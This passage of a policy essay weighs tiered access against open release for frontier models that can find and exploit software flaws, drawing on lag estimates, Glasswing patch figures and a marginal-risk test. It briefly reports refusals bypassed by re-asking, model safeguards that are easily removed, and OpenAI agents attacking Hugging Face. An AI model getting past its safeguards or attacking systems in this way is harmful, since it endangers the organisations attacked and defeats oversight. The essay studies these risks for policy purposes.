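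Dividing the work among the three looks better than giving the whole decision to any one of them. A legislature could set public criteria for each tier, and companies, which already screen applicants, could apply them. An independent body could hear appeals and check a sample of decisions, including approvals, since people who are wrongly approved rarely complain. The government could keep the power to stop access in an emergency, but only for a few days unless it gave reasons that a court could review.

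The Amazon report shows how this might work. The government could have suspended Fable for three days while independent testers ran the same prompts on weaker models. If their results had matched what Anthropic says it found, the suspension would have ended on 15 June instead of 1 July. If they had found that the method worked for serious attacks, the government would have had evidence to show a court and could have closed the model to Americans too.

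Anthropic supports a similar approach, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law whose process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Critics are suspicious of such support. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that rules of this kind fall hardest on open models, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing of developers. A company with hundreds of lawyers can comply with a licence more easily than a university can. That is a good reason to exempt weaker models and to keep developers out of the body that hears appeals, but the most capable models may still need review.

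### Foreign governments

Governments outside the US have little influence over these decisions. The June order treated allies and rivals alike. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under the order Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's British staff test the repaired version. Conner's list of unanswered questions also includes whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

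The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it can't force an American company to offer the model there or the US government to allow it. This weakens Europe's position in a dispute, because threatening to block a model puts less pressure on a government that has already blocked it.

Foreign businesses have similar worries. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a discussion between British and American lawyers, raises the question of access restrictions for organisations outside the US. A bank in Frankfurt that builds its security work around Mythos now has to plan for the possibility of losing access because of a letter from the US government. It could keep a second model from another country as a backup, but that costs money and the backup may be weaker.

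The US government has a reasonable claim to some control. American companies built these models, and US networks would be among the main targets of a criminal or foreign spy who misused them. A government that can legally stop the export of a missile guidance system is unlikely to accept having no say over a model that can break into a power company's systems. But this argument supports restrictions on particular countries and uses much better than a rule broad enough to exclude a Canadian paralegal.

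### Smaller firms

Small organisations can miss out on access even in the United States. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The aim is good, but officials who have to choose 100 partners in a few weeks will probably think first of companies they already know, and rural hospitals rarely have a representative in Washington.

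Delay matters more in security than in most fields. When a trusted partner finds a flaw and publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Organisations that install the fix the same day are safer than before, but a clinic that takes three months may be in more danger because the flaw is no longer secret. Early access for big software companies therefore helps small users only if somebody also helps those users update.

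A start-up that is training a model can't read the framework, so it does not know whether the government will want 30 days with the model. A month's delay is annoying for a large company, but a start-up with four months of money left would spend a quarter of it waiting.

### Middle-income countries

Organisations in middle-income countries often have all of these disadvantages. They are foreign, many are small by American standards, and few have the certificates or compliance staff that the higher tiers require. Project Glasswing's expansion to more than 15 countries was an improvement, but it still left out most of the world's nearly 200 countries.

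These countries do benefit from work done elsewhere. If a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Linux, a bank in Jakarta gets the repair for free. But many banks and tax offices also run software written for one country. American partners have little reason to examine that software, although a criminal with a good enough model has good reason to. The local programmers who know the software would be the best people to search it for flaws, but they may be the last to get a model that can help.

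Organisations abroad that are denied a hosted model also have trouble running their own. An open-weight model needs chips, and US anti-smuggling rules now make advanced ones harder to get in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil. Those rules restrict supply for reasons unrelated to whether, for example, a Brazilian hospital should have good security software. Limits on model access and on chip exports may each look sensible, but together they can leave an honest organisation with neither the hosted model nor the hardware to run another one.

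In some cases, a provider could reduce this gap with little effort by accepting certificates from national cybersecurity agencies, or by giving each agency places to hand out to local banks and utilities. Some agencies would choose badly, or give the places to their own intelligence services. A product that returns only repairs, like Claude Security, would be safer to offer in countries where the provider can't easily check applicants.

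### Do tiers concentrate power?

The case against tiers is that they can concentrate power, as well as treat particular applicants unfairly. If the best models help people write software, do research and break into computers, whoever controls access to them has influence over many other activities. The company that makes the model always has the highest tier of access. It can use the model for its own research, sell a weaker version to its competitors, and spend the profits on the next model. A government that can switch the model off gains power over the company and everyone who depends on the model.

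This advantage could grow over time. In a hypothetical case, full access to a model lets one company improve its products by 20% a year, while competitors using the public version manage 10%. If their products started out equally good, after five years the first company's would be about 2.49 times as good as at the start and its competitors' about 1.61 times, which would make the first company's more than 50% better. Competitors might copy the improvements, but even a modest difference in access could matter a great deal if it lasted.

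Open release avoids this problem because nobody can switch off a copy that somebody else holds. It also tends to lower prices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A small hospital using such a model can also change hosts if one treats it badly, whereas Mythos is available only from Anthropic.

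Supporters of tiers reply that unrestricted release also harms people. If a criminal uses a freely available model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients have no more say over that risk than a rejected applicant has over Anthropic. Those with the weakest defences, again including small organisations and poorer countries, are the most likely to suffer. Shevlane's point that open release gives users power over their own copy but none over other people's applies most strongly to such cases.

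Open release also doesn't divide power equally. A company with $20 million for chips could run about 100 copies of the largest Llama 3.1 model at once, while most schools couldn't buy the hardware for one. Renting hardware makes this much less of a problem for ordinary use, but the company could still run far more copies than a school.

The argument about concentration therefore seems strongest against tiers whose owners can admit or exclude people without explanation, and weaker against tiered access itself. It is also strongest for abilities that do little harm to others. There is hardly any reason to let a company or a government choose who may use a model that is better at chemistry homework or office work. But when a model can break into hospital systems, a hospital that never agreed to a security test also has an interest in who gets access.

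The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that would limit the largest developers' power without making their newest models public. Developers want an antitrust exemption to cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. Congress could grant the exemption to developers that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Small firms could then plan around the releases, and developers could still hold back a model that failed its evaluation.

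This is a promising idea, partly because competitors would have to give something in return for permission to work together. Its success would depend on the evaluation. A developer that wanted to keep its models closed would have a reason to want them to fail, and might not try very hard to make them safe enough to publish. The law could address this by ending the exemption for any company that went too long without a successful release.

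## Do tiers still help when similar models can be downloaded?

Publishing older models on a schedule only makes sense if holding back the newest ones does some good in the meantime. Critics of tiers doubt that it does, because open-weight models catch up quickly. A criminal who can't pass Anthropic's checks can wait a few months for a similar model to appear online. A small testing firm has to pay for background checks, company devices and certificates to get the same abilities, and it keeps paying even after criminals can download a similar model for free.

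The rules also mainly restrict people who would not have misused the model. A hospital's security team has to accept a refusal, while an attacker switches to another model. If the restricted model could have helped the hospital find its weak points in April, and the attacker gets an open equivalent in September, the hospital has lost five months of preparation because of the restriction. On this view, the hospital would have been better off if everybody had received the model on the first day.

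How serious this objection is depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do with it.

### How far open models lag behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and checked how far back it had to go to find a leading closed model that was not significantly better.

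Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. The index also leaves out models with too few public results, and models restricted by their developers are more likely to be left out.

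*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), directly measures the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, some that a data analyst might manage and others that call for ten years' experience in security. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, AISI looked for closed models that did about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

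A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, gives GLM-5.3 a lag of six to seven months on a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general abilities | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
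| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models from 2025, so its new result suggested that the gap was closing. Epoch's October figure is longer, but it comes from a different test. AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few such simulations and they contain no defenders or alarms.

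These figures describe how quickly open models caught up with earlier closed ones, and AISI warns that they do not predict when open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises a June article by Epoch researchers, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits. If open models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. The estimate is rough because it combines two different measures, but it falls within the period when Anthropic expected other companies to catch up.

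Later tests are consistent with a longer delay before downloadable models match the most capable closed ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports that CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models.

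An attacker who waits for a downloadable model may at least save money. AISI estimated that a full run of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got as far as Opus 4.5 did.

### What defenders did with their lead

Supporters of tiers reply that a delay is worth having if defenders use it. As long as developers restrict each new model at first, attackers who rely on open models will always be working with abilities that some defenders have had for months. The benefit depends on how much software the defenders repair before the attackers catch up.

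Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, provides most of the evidence. CNA reports that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities were rated high or critical by October.

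Much less is known about the repairs. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches released by early October. CNA and Help Net Security covered the same announcement without giving this figure, and Punto Informatico does not specify which flaws the patches fixed. If each patch fixed one flaw, organisations had repaired about 7% of the 134,500 flaws, or 28% of the 33,000 serious ones if all the patches went to those. Both shares could be somewhat low because one patch can fix several flaws.

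At that speed, a four-month lead is too short. The 9,300 patches made in the six months since Glasswing began average 1,550 a month, or 6,200 in four months. Even if every patch had fixed a serious flaw, organisations would have fixed only about 19% of the 33,000 serious flaws before an open equivalent arrived. A seven-month lead would raise this to about 33%. To fix them all in four months, organisations would have had to work more than five times as fast.

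The calculation is crude, because repairs usually start slowly and organisations differ greatly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it got Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla can do much more with a four-month lead than an open-source project with one volunteer, because it has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that some maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

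The usual rules for reporting flaws also take up much of the lead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that finders normally keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is available. If a partner reports a flaw one month into a four-month lead, the software's maker can take the full 90 days to patch it, finishing just as the lead ends.

Users then still have to receive and install the patch. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. Anthropic found the same danger with its own models and notes that attackers used to need scarce experts for this work.

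### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

Outsiders can check only the open-source part of the project, where repairs look very slow. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, the security company VulnCheck compares 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records by 2 November.

Dividing one number by the other gives a misleading 0.6%, because the larger number includes every suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked them (Anthropic, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gives a better basis. Anthropic had logged 7,349 findings in its public register, and 5,276 remained after it removed duplicates and withdrawn entries. On that basis, maintainers had fixed about 4%.

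That is still a small share, and some of the reports wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 by early November and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic admits it does not have enough people to check every suspected flaw. In October, it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once.

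The 217 fixes do not disprove the figure of 9,300, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without appearing in Anthropic's register (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). But outsiders can't confirm those repairs either. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic published impressive totals without the details needed to judge them.

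According to Punto Informatico, the totals also come from only 33 organisations, which reported an average of about 3,900 flaws each. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. This is plausible because Glasswing had about 200 partners, but organisations that found many flaws may have been more willing to supply data.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the same organisations would have found if they had spent as much time and money with a model that anyone could use. Mozilla's results allow a partial comparison. It found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, but it may also have put more effort into the Mythos search. Epoch researchers raised this difficulty about Glasswing as a whole, in an article summarised by jc-aiwiki. They accepted that Mythos was much better at writing exploits, but could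 not separate its contribution to finding flaws from that of the surge in spending.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure only what Mythos adds for defenders. What the restriction achieved also depends on what attackers would have done with access to Mythos in April.

### Marginal risk before and after an open equivalent

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess a release's marginal risk, the added harm that NTIA also considered that year. They wanted anyone who claims that an open model is dangerous to compare it with existing tools, such as search engines and closed models, and to account for existing defences. They found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

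Their test has six steps. The table applies them to the release of a model that can write exploits for many recently discovered flaws.

| Step | Nobody can download a similar model yet | People can already download a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A criminal with little skill breaks into a hospital | The same |
| Estimate the existing risk | Skilled criminals can do it, and weaker models help a little | Unskilled criminals can do it too |
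| List the existing defences | Updates, firewalls and security staff | The same, plus any repairs made during the lead |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The new model completes attacks that no open model can | The two models complete much the same attacks |
| Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | With difficulty, while thousands of serious flaws remain | Little added risk is left to defend against |
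| State the uncertainties | Could an open model do the same with better supporting software? | Are the models also equal on tasks nobody has tested? |

In the first case, the restriction prevents a real increase in risk, which may justify the burden of checks on honest users. In the second, the checks mostly send people to another model, so the provider should relax them. A tier for exploit writing should therefore have a review date, and the provider should repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model appears.

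The restriction still has some use after an open equivalent appears. A large open model needs expensive or rented hardware, and some criminals will choose whatever is most convenient. In the ShinyHunters cases, at least some attackers still used Claude through stolen keys in 2026, when they could have downloaded another model. Blocking them on a hosted service slows them down, and the provider may catch them.

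The test can also miss risk that builds up as many developers apply it one after another. If each new open model makes attackers 5% more effective than the last one did, every developer could truthfully call its own marginal risk small, but after ten releases attackers would be about 63% more effective. Evaluators could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the open models of January 2026.

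Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a copy of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then compared that copy with other open models. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it did test the kind of version that someone might build to misuse the model.

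### Can open models keep their safeguards?

People can currently remove the safeguards from most downloaded models cheaply. If those safeguards stayed in place, a developer could publish a capable model with much less risk.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist removal. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues trained models that were meant to keep dangerous knowledge inaccessible even after hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that fairly small changes to the test could make such protection fail, and that developers could easily overestimate how durable it was.

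Leaving the knowledge out from the start has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the removed subjects, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so the filter offers less protection against a user who already has the right documents.

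This method would probably work less well against hacking. A developer can remove specialist papers on viruses from the training data and still have a useful general model, but a model that can repair software needs much of the same knowledge as one that can attack it.

The leading open models of 2026 still seem to have this problem. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals simply by asking again, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work in the joint British and American test. In July, AISI said that several measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk from open models, but that none guarantees safety.

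### The case for opening the newest models

Supporters of open release can cite the Glasswing results too. If repairs are the bottleneck, as Anthropic says, it seems odd to keep the best tools from most of the people who repair software. Models can write patches and find flaws, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches. The hundreds of thousands of defenders outside the programme could repair a lot of the software that its two hundred organisations cannot.

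A downloaded model is also more dependable in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A team in the middle of an attack can't wait two weeks for approval, and it may not want to send evidence of the break-in to another company. Nobody else can change or withdraw the team's copy, whereas customers who relied on Claude Fable 5 in June lost it for 19 days. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more.

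These are good reasons to want strong open models, but some of them support wide access more than open weights. A volunteer maintainer can get patches from a hosted product such as Claude Security without being able to use the model to attack other people's systems. The case for open weights is stronger for organisations that must keep their data in-house, or that can't trust an American company or government to keep the service running.

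### The case for holding them back

Attackers can also start using a new model faster than most defenders can. In The Next Web's article, Henry Papadatos of the AI risk organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. An attacker needs only one flaw the hospital hasn't fixed, and the hospital may have to test every update before installing it on medical equipment.

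Attackers take an interest in new open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how to misuse GLM-5.2 in the month it came out. This makes it harder to argue that only researchers would benefit from an early release, though it does not prove that the hackers carried out more attacks.

Withholding a harmless model is also easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one, because a developer can publish a model later but can't recall it once people have downloaded it. This argument is strongest for a model that is well ahead of anything people can download, and weak for one that only matches existing open models, because withholding it changes little for attackers.

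### Opening models after a delay

A developer could offer its newest model to vetted defenders first and publish the weights later. Access tiers would give defenders a lead during the delay, and afterwards everyone would have the benefits of open weights. xAI did something similar, though not as part of a security plan, when it published Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Elon Musk called it the company's best model of the previous year. People could already download stronger models by then, so the release probably added very little risk.

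The length of the delay matters a lot. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was about as long as the average time to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos, according to The Indian Express. That is long enough for a few partners to report urgent problems, but far too short to patch thousands of flaws. At Glasswing's average pace, organisations would need nearly 11 months to release patches for half of the 33,000 serious flaws.

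Publishing on a fixed date would be easy to plan around, but defenders might still be unprepared when it came. The developer could instead publish once an open equivalent exists, which would add little risk but also give the public little that it could not already download. A third option is to publish once the makers of the most important software have fixed an agreed share of its serious flaws and sent the updates to users. This seems the best fit for cybersecurity, if an independent body checks the figures and sets a final deadline. Without the deadline, a company that was slow to repair its products could delay the release for everyone.

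Delaying wider access doesn't work if another developer publishes a similar model in the meantime. If American developers waited a year and Chinese developers kept catching up within seven months, the last five months would protect nobody and would mainly send users to the Chinese models. Developers should regularly check whether the delay still has a purpose, and shorten it if it does not.

A delay also helps only if defenders can use the time. Software makers can repair many flaws in six months if they have the staff. If a model could help someone design a new pathogen, defenders could do little in six months beyond some planning and perhaps stockpiling, because new vaccines and better ventilation in public buildings usually take much longer. For that kind of model, the developer would need evidence that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge, no matter how long the developer had already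 waited.
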